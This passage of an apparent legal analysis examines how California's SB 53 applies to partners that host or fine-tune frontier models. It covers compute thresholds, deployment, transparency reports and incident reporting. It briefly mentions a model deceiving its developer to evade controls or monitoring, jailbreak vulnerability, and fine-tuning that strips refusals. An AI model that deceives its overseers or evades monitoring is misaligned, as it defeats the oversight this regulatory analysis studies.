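The objection to the own-compute reading is that it leaves some powerful models with little oversight. Curl points to application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which could fine-tune models with published weights and offer capabilities near the frontier without being covered. This oversight gap is often smaller in a licensing partnership. If the lab used more than 10^26 operations itself, it is already a frontier developer and has its own duties for the original model. The gap is widest when neither company passed that threshold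 alone but their combined total does.

Two other publications are compatible with either reading because they don't specify whether a company must count another company's work. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, and HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) includes fine-tuning in it. Nelson Mullins leans towards the inherited-compute reading, advising companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute. The list is worth making, but a partner should record its own computation and the lab's separately.

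### Three cases

In the first case, a partner adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a lab's model trained with 3 × 10^26. The new version is still a frontier model, because its total is 3.05 × 10^26. But the partner has used only 5% of SB 53's compute threshold, so on the own-compute reading the lab is the only frontier developer. This is the typical commercial case, and it is where the inherited-compute reading is least plausible, because the partner would count as a developer of one of the world's largest models after adding less than 2% to the training compute.

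In the second, much harder case, a partner adds 6 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The result meets the definition of a frontier model, but on the own-compute reading it has no frontier developer, because neither the lab nor the partner used enough compute alone. This is so even though the partner did more than half of the training. The inherited-compute reading avoids this gap by making the partner responsible. It also fits the words "preceding foundation model", which do not require the earlier model to have been a frontier model.

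A case like this would be the natural one for the Attorney General to use to test the inherited-compute reading in court, because the partner would be a serious developer rather than an incidental user. But the words "the person has used" would be the same as in the first case, and a court could not easily give them a different meaning just because the partner had done more work. It would be more natural for the Legislature to add a rule for large modifications, as SB 1047 did.

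In the third case, a partner uses 9 × 10^25 operations to further train a model that the lab trained with 2 × 10^26. That is 45% of the original compute, which exceeds the EU's one-third threshold. On the own-compute reading of California's law, the partner is still 10^25 operations short of the threshold, which doesn't depend on the size of the lab's model.

The opposite can happen when the original model is larger. A partner that adds 1.1 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 increases the training compute by only 22%. The partner stays below the EU's threshold but is a frontier developer in California on both readings.

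The table below compares these cases. The EU column applies only the compute test and assumes that the partner knows the lab's figure and places its version on the Union market.

| Original model | Partner adds | Total | Frontier developer if only its own compute counts? | Frontier developer if it inherits the lab's? | EU provider of the new version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 3.05 × 10^26 | No | Yes | No (1.7% of the original) |
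| 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes (120%) |
| 2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes (45%) |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No (22%) |

If the lab kept its training compute secret and the partner could not estimate it, the partner in the first row would also become the EU provider, because its 5 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24. If SB 53 counts only the partner's own compute, the lab's secrecy would not affect the partner's status in California.

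A partner that wants to be safe on both readings only needs to know whether the lab's model and its own additions together exceed 10^26 operations. The lab can settle this in the licence without disclosing its exact figure, for example by confirming that it used less than 4 × 10^25. If the total exceeds 10^26, the partner can decide whether to prepare the basic transparency report as a precaution. The report would be a small burden for the partner in the second case, but a disproportionate one for a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own product manuals.

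### Hosting, rebranding and commissioning

A partner that only hosts the lab's model does not meet the definition on either reading, because it has trained nothing. The statute counts the computing power used to train a model, so the number of customers the partner has and the computing power it uses to answer them are irrelevant. HSF Kramer describes the law as aimed at developers, not deployers (companies that use other people's models).

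Rebranding a model doesn't make a partner a frontier developer either. The EU's definition of a provider refers to the name or trademark under which a company markets its model, but SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not. If the cloud company sells the lab's unchanged model as its own legal assistant, the lab remains the frontier developer, even if customers never see the lab's name. The lab also remains the frontier developer if a partner adds instructions, a database or a filter without training the model.

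The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that partner with developers of large models to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority. The advice is sensible for contracts, since a lab may need information from its partners, but it does not imply that a partnership makes a company a frontier developer.

A client that commissions a model could be a frontier developer even if a contractor trains it. Suppose a bank orders a new model from a contractor, pays for 2 × 10^26 operations and can stop the run. The bank has arguably "initiated the training" and used the computing power through its contractor, while the contractor has trained the model. SB 53 does not limit the role to one company, so both could be frontier developers. Under the EU AI Act, the bank alone would be the provider if it brought the model to market.

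Many large cloud companies train their own models. A company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train one is already a frontier developer, regardless of what it does with the lab's model. The rules on deployment determine how far its duties extend to models it only offers to customers.

### The revenue test and affiliates

The $500 million test for large frontier developers counts all the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. *Out of Control*, citing the NAICS Association, reports that about 9,100 US companies had sales above that level in 2024, among them banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. But the test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, and almost all of these companies fall outside SB 53 because they have never trained a frontier model.

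Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company's status can change on 1 January even if its models haven't changed. A frontier developer with $480 million in revenue in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2028.

The committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million. The trade associations objected that a company's size does not reliably indicate how dangerous its models are. They cited the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. That group warned against such thresholds and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model.

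An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. The chapter does not define control. California's Corporations Code, which uses almost the same definition of an affiliate, generally defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A court would probably start with that definition of control, but would not have to follow it because it comes from another code.

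A large minority stake does not by itself give a partner control of a lab. Suppose a partner with $10 billion in revenue owns 30% of a lab that earned $300 million last year, and the other shareholders can outvote it. The companies are probably not affiliates, in which case the lab is a frontier developer but not a large one. But if agreements with the other shareholders let the partner appoint most of the board, the partner controls the lab. Their combined revenue of $10.3 billion would then make the lab a large frontier developer.

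Veto rights are harder to assess. A right to block a merger protects an investor's money without letting the investor run the company. A veto over the annual budget and the appointment of senior managers comes closer to control, particularly if the lab also depends on the partner's computers. SB 53 contains no test for when veto rights amount to control. The question doesn't matter for a lab whose own revenue exceeds $500 million.

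A partner does not become a frontier developer through affiliation with one. The basic definition refers only to what "the person" has trained and used, and "affiliates" appears only in the definition of a large frontier developer. A parent company that controls a lab can therefore make the lab a large frontier developer without being a frontier developer itself.

A corporate group could try to use the same wording to stay under the threshold by dividing a model's training between subsidiaries. If two subsidiaries each used 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither would have passed 10^26. A court could still find that the parent initiated the training and intended to use all the computing power, because it planned the whole run. Internal plans and budgets would be the obvious evidence.

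### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses a similar compute threshold. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and amended it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version dealt with two situations that SB 53 leaves out.

One was distillation, the training of one model to imitate another. The chart in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) lists two kinds of frontier model in that version. A model qualified if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or if a developer made it by distilling a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute.

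This clause would have reached fewer partners than it seems, because the duties fell on a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A partner that distilled the lab's model for $6 million and had trained no other frontier model would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

SB 53 has no clause on distillation. A partner that trains a new model on the lab's outputs does not fine-tune the lab's model, so the lab's computation probably wouldn't count toward the partner's total even under the inherited-compute reading. Curl warns that a company could exploit this by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one with similar abilities that falls outside the law. A company that trained the large model with more than 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer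 because of that model, so the gap is more useful to a partner that didn't train it.

The other situation was an outright transfer. Under section 1420 of the version passed in June 2025, a person who received the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became the large developer and took over the seller's duties if the seller kept none of those rights. An ordinary hosting or fine-tuning licence would not have met this condition, because the lab keeps its rights and usually continues to sell the model itself.

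SB 53's definitions contain no such rule. If a lab sells a partner all rights in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the lab would remain the model's frontier developer because it trained the model, and the partner would not become one by buying it. If the partner buys the lab as a subsidiary, the lab keeps its status, and the partner's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

The March 2026 amendments brought New York's law closer to California's and replaced the compute-spending test with a revenue test. A partner that plans to distil a model or buy one outright should check both points in the text that applies from January 2027 rather than in descriptions of the 2025 version.

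SB 53 does not expressly limit its coverage to developers based in California, and it does not exempt universities. The New York bill that Gluck compared with it covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempted universities engaged in academic research.

### Whether the definitions will change

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on all three definitions by 1 June 2026. In early August 2026, the state's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January deadline but no filed report.

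Under the statute, the Department can only recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, and the Legislature would have to pass an amendment to adopt them. Curl writes that the Department can update the definition, but the statute does not give it that power.

Curl suggests that the Department count the cumulative compute behind a model but limit the definition of a frontier developer to companies with a substantial AI development business. The proposal would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It would settle the question of inherited compute but create a dispute over what counts as substantial. For example, a partner that sells one heavily modified model alongside a large software business could argue either way.

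A threshold for the partner's own modifications would be easier to apply. California could borrow SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations or the EU's one-third threshold. Either would cover the partner in the third case but not the one in the first. To cover the partner in the second case, the rule would also have to apply to modifications of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because SB 1047's clause applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

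In May 2026, the three definitions on the Department's page still matched the enacted text. Amendments passed in a regular session of the California Legislature normally take effect on the following 1 January, so a partner planning a training run for 2027 should check the current code before starting it.

Federal law could affect SB 53's definitions because the Department must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents, which would change how a frontier developer reports but not which companies are frontier developers.

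In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal SB 53, whose definitions would lose their force only if Congress overrode them or a court held that federal law or the Constitution overrides them. A licence that assigns duties by reference to SB 53 should therefore specify what happens if the law changes or stops applying, since the partner may still want the lab's safety information when no statute requires the lab to publish it.

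## Who must publish and report when a partner deploys a model in California?

In most partnerships, the lab must publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model. The report can be due on the day the lab gives the partner the weights, before the partner has any customers. A partner that is not a frontier developer never has to publish one, even if it changes the model heavily. The lab must also report critical safety incidents, probably including those involving an unchanged copy of the model on the partner's computers. Its deadline runs only from the day it discovers the incident.

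### When a lab deploys a model

Under section 22757.11(e) of SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition does not require a sale, a public launch or an end user. A lab that licenses its model's weights to a single cloud company has therefore deployed the model.

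Suppose a lab copies its weights to a cloud company's data centre on 1 March, the cloud company opens the service to customers on 1 April, and the lab launches its own chatbot on 1 May. If the cloud company may run the model from 1 March, the lab must publish its report by that day. If the lab keeps the encryption keys until the cloud service opens, the cloud company cannot use the files it stores before then, and the better reading is that the report is due by 1 April. A lab that rents servers for its own service does not deploy the model to the servers' owner, because the owner has no permission to use it.

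An early deadline makes it harder for a lab to keep a launch secret, because the lab must publish the report on its website. The lab may redact trade secrets, but it must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, so competitors would still learn that a new model exists. The lab doesn't have to name the partner. It needs to list only "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so it can leave out terms that appear only in one partner's licence. A system card, which labs commonly publish with a new model, counts as the report if it contains the required information.

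SB 53 has no exemption for small or private releases. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a category for them, "low-risk external deployments", and allows the company to skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. If such a release gave one partner a new frontier model for commercial use, Google would still have to publish a transparency report. The report's section on risk could be short, since a large developer only has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework.

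SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a lab whose federal contract requires secrecy may not have to make the report.

### Access to develop or evaluate the model

A lab is not deploying a model when it gives a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception covers a company that tests the model's safety, and a contractor that fine-tunes it for the lab before release.

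The exception concerns development of the frontier model itself. The Nelson Mullins guide paraphrases it as making the model available primarily for development or evaluation, which a software company could take to include developing its own app. But under the statute, a partner that spends six months building a legal assistant on the lab's model is developing the assistant, not the model, so the lab deployed the model at the start of those six months.

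Fine-tuning is harder to classify. The exception should apply when the partner's training contributes to the model the lab is building, but not when the partner is making a version for its own business. A partner could argue that all fine-tuning counts as developing a frontier model, because SB 53 includes it in a model's training compute. But the definition of "deploy" expressly includes making a model available for modification, and the word "modification" would cover little if all fine-tuning fell under the exception.

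Some partners both help develop a model and use it in their own work. Suppose a lab gives a hospital group an unfinished model for three months. Doctors score its answers, the lab trains on the scores, and the group also tries the model on discharge letters. If the letters are a small trial, development is still the primary purpose. If the group pays for every letter and uses the model in all its hospitals, the lab has probably deployed it. The statute lists no factors for deciding the primary purpose, but the contract, the payments and how the lab uses the results would be obvious evidence.

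The purpose can also change. Once the lab allows a tester to serve customers, the lab is making the model available for use, and the report is due by that day. A tester that sells access without permission is breaking its contract, and the lab should not count as having deployed the model for that purpose.

Trials with real users raise the same issue. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* provides for "controlled deployments" to a limited percentage of a product's users, for example to compare two versions. Meta makes a preliminary assessment before some of these trials and publishes its findings with the later full release. For a new frontier model, that timing complies with SB 53 only if the trial is mainly an evaluation, which becomes harder to argue the longer the trial lasts and the more paying customers it includes.

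### A partner with a frontier model of its own

Suppose a cloud company is a frontier developer because of a model it trained, and also sells access to the models of four rival labs. A small difference in SB 53's wording makes it uncertain whether the company must publish transparency reports for the rival labs' models too.

The duties to write a framework, summarise risks from internal use and report incidents all refer to the developer's own frontier models. The duty to publish a transparency report applies when "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model", without specifying that the model must be its own. The cloud company would report only on models it developed under the narrow reading, and on every new frontier model it offers under the broad one. Both readings rest on the text alone, with no ruling, official guidance or published commentary to support them.

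The wording favours the broad reading, since the drafters wrote "its" elsewhere and left it out here. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier developer's "storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, whoever trained the model. Under that reading, if each of the four labs released three frontier models a year, the cloud company would have to publish 12 additional reports a year. As a large frontier developer, it could be fined up to $12 million for publishing none of them. It would also have to find out which models took more than 10^26 operations to train, which the labs may not disclose.

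The narrow reading fits the rest of the law better. A large developer's framework must explain when "its frontier models" have changed enough to require a new report, which suggests that the reports are about those models too. The report must also summarise risk assessments made under that framework, and the framework does not cover rivals' models. The broad reading would also treat hosts inconsistently. If two cloud companies offered the same model in the same way, only the one that had trained some other frontier model would have to publish.

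The word "new" may also limit the broad reading. The rival lab has already deployed its model by handing it over, so the host is not deploying a new model unless "new" means new to the host.

A host that wants to comply under both readings can publish a basic report for each model, taking most of the content from the lab's system card. If the host is a large frontier developer, it should also state which risk assessments, if any, it made under its own framework. Linking to the lab's report may not be enough, because the developer required to publish the report must do so on its own website.

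Two other rules can apply to a rival's model even on the narrow reading. A frontier developer may not make false statements about catastrophic risk from "its frontier models" or about "its management of catastrophic risk", and the second ban is not limited to its own models. A cloud company that falsely claimed to screen a rival model's customers for bioweapons work could violate it. The whistleblower rules cover risks from a frontier developer's storage or deployment of any foundation model, so they would protect a safety employee who reported a serious danger in how the company hosts the rival's model.

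### When a partner modifies the model

A frontier developer must also issue a report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Out of Control criticised this wording for not specifying who made the changes. The original developer might not know about a partner's modification, or might be unable to get the information it needed. If it had published the weights, the modifier could even be anonymous. The post nevertheless concluded that the bill appeared to hold the original developer responsible and expose it to fines.

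The post addressed a late version of the bill. It describes the $500 million revenue test and the "frontier AI framework", which the amendments of 5 September 2025 introduced. The California Assembly's analysis of those amendments lists the change from "safety and security protocols" to frameworks. The post treats the report as a duty of large frontier developers only, but under the enacted law every frontier developer must publish the basic version. It also quotes a definition of frontier developer that refers to a "foundation model", where the enacted text has "frontier model". Neither difference affects the criticism, because the enacted law contains the disputed phrase and omits the clarifying sentence that the post proposed.

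The criticism is still mostly wrong about the enacted text. The duty falls on the frontier developer that deploys the modified version. If the cloud company retrains the lab's model on its own initiative and sells the result to law firms, the cloud company makes that version available. The lab made only the original available and has already reported on it. SB 53 also imposes no general duty to update a transparency report after a model's release, so the lab does not have to revise its report each time a partner changes the model.

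The critics could reply that the lab indirectly made the modified version available by licensing the weights for that purpose. But the definition of "deploy" does not mention indirect supply, whereas the definition of "affiliate" in the same section covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". The one-sentence amendment would have removed the doubt. Anthropic's outline for a federal law has the same ambiguity, since it calls for updates to system cards "if models are substantially modified" without specifying by whom.

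The rule's weakness is that there may be no report on the cloud company's modified version. If the company is not a frontier developer, neither it nor the lab has to publish anything about that version. If the company is a frontier developer because of another model, the case for requiring a report from it is stronger than when it hosts a rival's model unchanged, because it made the changes and knows what they were.

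A lab must publish a report on a partner's changes if it deploys the changed version itself. This could happen when the partner worked as the lab's contractor, or when the lab takes back the partner's version and sells it. It could also happen when a bank fine-tunes a model through the lab's interface, because the lab then offers the bank the new version from its own machines. Few fine-tuning jobs of this kind would change a model substantially, and the lab can inspect the training data and test the result.

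### How labs define a substantial modification

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it decides when its models have changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers, which don't need a framework, have to interpret the term on their own.

The published frameworks differ in how far they answer the question. Google's has an explicit test, and Meta's lists the releases for which it will publish what it calls a preparedness report. OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 as a response to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Neither that framework nor the June 2026 framework of xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, has a definition, so the table gives their closest provisions.

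| Company | Rule in its framework |
|---|---|
| Google | A later version is substantially modified if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks |
| Meta | A significant update needs a new report if it uses substantially more compute than the cumulative total for the last version with a report, if the model crosses a risk threshold, or if changes such as new tools materially increase capabilities in the risk areas |
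| OpenAI | No definition; for models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training |
| xAI | No definition; xAI may run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, or when it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has changed |

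These rules can lead to different results for the same change. Suppose a developer adds 40% to a model's training compute, which makes it much better at mathematics but no closer to any dangerous capability. Meta's rule would probably require a report because of the added compute, although the framework does not define a "substantial" increase. Under Google's rule, the new version would not be substantially modified, because the reasons for accepting the model's risks would still hold.

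Google's rule also depends on an increase in capability. A modification that only removed a model's training to refuse dangerous requests would not make the model more capable, so it might not meet the first part of the test. The modified model could still be much more dangerous when used by a partner's customers. Meta promises to update an existing report when circumstances materially alter its risk assessment, which would fit this case better.

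A partner that is a large frontier developer would apply the test in its own framework, so the lab's definition does not bind it. A large developer whose framework has no definition takes some legal risk. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer fails to publish "a compliant document", and could argue that listing when it re-evaluates a model does not explain when a new transparency report is due. The developer could answer that the list describes its process, which is all SB 53 requires.

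A framework can also commit a lab to act on events at a partner. Meta promises to update its report if a model was involved in a major incident, and it does not limit this promise to incidents on its own services. Because a large frontier developer can be fined for not following its framework, an incident at a partner could require an updated report even if SB 53 itself would not.

### Incidents involving a partner's copy

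A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". An unchanged copy in a partner's data centre is most naturally read as one of the lab's models, because the lab trained it. The definition of a critical safety incident also does not depend on whose computers held the weights.

It is less certain whether a modified copy is still the lab's model. The cloud company added only 0.5% to the lab's training compute, so its version's abilities come almost entirely from the lab. Google's framework treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities come primarily from the same original training run. Google uses that definition for its own testing, not to interpret SB 53, but it is a sensible approach to light fine-tuning. The words "pertaining to" are also broad, so an incident with the partner's version may pertain to the original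 if an ability of the original made the harm possible. If the partner did most of the training, the lab could reasonably argue that the version is no longer its model.

Many serious events fall outside the reporting duty. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter definition in June, under which unauthorised removal of the weights would count even if nobody was hurt. A death caused by a partner's chatbot giving wrong medical advice would probably not count, because it involves no stolen weights or loss of control, and catastrophic risk requires harm on a much larger scale.

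Deception by a model counts as a reportable incident only if the model deceives "the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls. If the cloud company is not a frontier developer and a model running there evades its monitoring, then on a literal reading the lab would have to report the event only if the model also deceived the lab.

The 15-day period begins when the frontier developer discovers the incident. Suppose thieves copy the weights from a partner's data centre on 1 March and the lab hears of it the next day. The lab does not have to report yet. On 10 July the thieves use the model in an attack that injures two people, and the partner realises at once that the stolen copy was involved. If the lab learns this on 20 July, it has until 4 August to report.

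The date could be earlier if the partner was acting as the lab's agent, for example by monitoring incidents on its behalf. California law generally attributes an agent's knowledge to its principal when the agent should have passed it on. The Attorney General could then argue that the lab discovered the incident on 10 July and had to report by 25 July.

A developer must alert the police or another authority within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. On a literal reading, this duty does not apply if thieves have stolen the weights and threaten an attack the next day, because the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. The lab should clearly warn the police anyway.

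Labs can file a report before they have a full account of the incident and amend it later. The initial report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The California Department of Technology directs developers to file with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a partner with no duty to report can still notify the state directly.

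SB 53 does not require a partner to tell the lab about an incident, so the lab depends on its contract and its own monitoring. OpenAI lists several sources of information about incidents: automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. It does not mention partners separately. xAI's (2025) December framework relied on testing, real-time monitoring and public comments on the social network X. The June 2026 version added feedback from companies that modify or build on its models. This feedback is useful when a lab licenses its weights, because the lab's automated monitoring may not extend to a partner's servers.

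The lab's usual responses may not work there either. For example, xAI's framework provides for revoking users' access and temporarily shutting a system down, but a lab can do this only if it controls the computers or the partner cooperates.

Because both periods start with discovery, a lab that learns little about its partners' copies will have little to report. SB 53 limits the benefit of not knowing for large frontier developers, whose frameworks must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which arguably include privately licensed copies because the public cannot obtain them. If a lab claimed to monitor every deployment in real time but could not monitor its partners' copies, the Attorney General could treat the claim as a false statement about the lab's compliance with its framework.

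## Does training compute identify the modifications that matter?

Training compute is a useful first filter but a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. A partner can make a model much better at a narrow task with a small fraction of the original compute, or use a third of it without changing anything that matters for safety. Testing the model's behaviour would be more accurate, but a partner can do that only after training, and regulators have not set a threshold for the results. Compute thresholds have also become less reliable for whole models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below SB 53's threshold.

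### The case for counting computation

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute thresholds depend on scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute, data, model size and performance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute only to find models that deserve a closer look, and then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs. They also recommend updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures.

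The main advantage of a compute test for a partner is that its lawyer can apply the test before training starts, because the partner knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. An authority can later check the partner's figure against the partner's hardware records and cloud bills.

Compute thresholds also spare most small companies, because large training runs are expensive. According to a California Assembly analysis, the committee added a revenue test to the definition of a large developer to further avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The EU's one-third test has no revenue condition, so a small company that heavily retrains a small model can become its provider.

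### Small modifications with large effects

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares three families of fine-tuned models with their base models. Developers had fine-tuned Bloomz and Flan to follow instructions, and Minerva on mathematics. In every case, the fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original training compute, but it could still significantly affect test scores, particularly for narrow tasks.

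The effect on general performance was much smaller. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant improvement of about 2% only once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. Compute is therefore a better guide to a model's general ability than to its skill in one field. This is a serious weakness in a safety rule based on compute, because the danger may come from a single field, such as virology.

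These experiments measured test scores, which can change independently of how dangerous a model is. If a partner's fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the model becomes more dangerous even if its capabilities stay the same.

Such a change may also need little compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. If the same is true of trained refusals, a partner could accidentally weaken them in a small training run meant to teach the model something else.

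Training compute is also an unreliable guide to the safety of whole models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that SB 53's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and hijacking. A partner that builds on a model below the threshold may therefore start with weaker safeguards and have no transparency report in which to check them.

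### Large modifications with small effects

Pistillo and Villalobos report that researchers generally think fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's existing abilities without adding much to them. If that is also true of large fine-tuning runs, some partners will cross the one-third threshold without making the model more dangerous. For example, a publisher might use compute equal to 40% of the original training compute to improve a model's Finnish and Estonian without changing its knowledge of weapons.

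There is less evidence about such cases than about small modifications. The 14.4% figure is less than half the EU's one-third threshold, and most past fine-tuning has been far smaller than either. Training on a third as much text as the lab did is closer to a second round of original training, which could add new abilities.

Some modifications are meant to make a model safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues list unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove information from a model, and pruning, which simplifies it. Both use compute and are likely to make the model less capable. A partner that used 35% of the original compute to remove knowledge about pathogens would exceed the EU threshold, as would a partner that used the same amount to add it.

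The European Commission can correct this error through case-by-case assessment, but the partner cannot be sure of its status until the Commission accepts the partner's test results.

### Routes around the thresholds

A developer can also obtain a more capable model with less compute than is normally necessary. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute several techniques save, and recommend that regulators take the savings into account.

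| Technique | How it saves training compute | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | An existing model helps to train a new one | Up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% |
| More computation per answer | The model works longer on each question after training | About 100 times less training for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer |

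For example, suppose a partner uses the outputs of a lab's model to train a new model with 2 × 10^25 operations. With the maximum saving, the new model could match one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 would cover the larger training run but not the partner's. With the maximum saving from expansion, a run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations could produce the same result as one of 10^26 operations.

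The last row matters to partners that never train anything. A cloud company that hosts a lab's model can let it work longer on each question, and neither law counts that computation. Pistillo and Villalobos find that this extra computation can substitute for training compute, but only within limits. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Few customers would pay for this routinely, but an attacker with one valuable target might pay for it.

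The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. Part of the paper concerns President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. The EU and California already count all the compute a lab itself uses for fine-tuning, which closes this loophole for labs.

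Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% figure is still a useful comparison for partners. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15% is 7.5 × 10^24, less than half of the EU's one-third threshold of 1.7 × 10^25. But they chose the figure to decide whether fine-tuning should count toward a model's total training compute, not whether a partner should have a provider's duties. A general performance improvement of about 2% would be a weak reason to impose those duties.

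A threshold can also change how companies train. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold gives providers an incentive to stay below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". A partner has the same incentive and might choose distillation over fine-tuning for legal reasons, even if fine-tuning would preserve more of the lab's safety training.

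### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published an alternative framework by outside experts, Pacchiardi and colleagues. The framework compares the behavior of the original and modified models, either directly or by predicting the change from information about the modification. It does not represent the Commission's position.

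For the direct comparison, the authors prefer capability profiles. An evaluator tests both models on tasks of increasing difficulty and gives each a level in four broad cognitive domains. The evaluator then adds up the differences:

d = |C1 − C1′| + |C2 − C2′| + |C3 − C3′| + |C4 − C4′|

C1 to C4 are the original model's levels, and the marked values are the modified model's. If the total exceeds a set threshold, the modified model could count as new, or meet one of several criteria for counting as new.

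One reason for choosing this sum is that successive changes add up when they move each capability in the same direction. If a partner raises one capability's level by 0.5 in each of two rounds, the distance from the original is 1. Comparing the final version with the lab's original would also avoid the dispute over whether a partner must add the compute from separate rounds.

However, the sum can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the original model has levels of 3, 4, 2 and 5. One partner raises every level by 0.5, and another raises only the third, from 2 to 4. Both versions are at a distance of 2 from the original. The largest single difference, a measure also discussed in the paper, is 0.5 for the first version and 2 for the second, so it would identify the second as the one with a sharp change in one area.

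Even the largest difference would not reflect a change too narrow to affect a whole domain. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this, and consider capability profiles suitable if the law is meant to cover broad changes, but not if the model has only improved at a few specific tasks. A partner that trained a model on virology protocols could therefore sharply increase the model's risk while barely changing its profile.

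The framework's other direct measure looks at individual answers. Both models take the same multiple-choice tests, and a measure called CAPA calculates how much more often they agree than chance would predict:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 90% of them. Two independent models with the same accuracy would agree on about 65%, so the result is about 0.71. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between independent models. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. A partner that uses the model through an interface may see only the answers and have to use a simpler version, which predicts changes in behaviour less well.

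This measure can detect a narrow change if the evaluator chooses questions from the right field. For example, an authority worried about biological weapons could test both models on biology alone. But the evaluator has to know which field to test, because covering every field would be impractical. Two equally capable models can also give different answers, so a low result does not by itself show higher risk.

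Neither measure is designed to show whether a model's tendency to do harm has increased. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile, which would describe a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but leave this for future work. It may be the most important addition for a safety rule, because a partner can weaken a model's refusals without changing any of its capability levels.

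### Predicting the change without full tests

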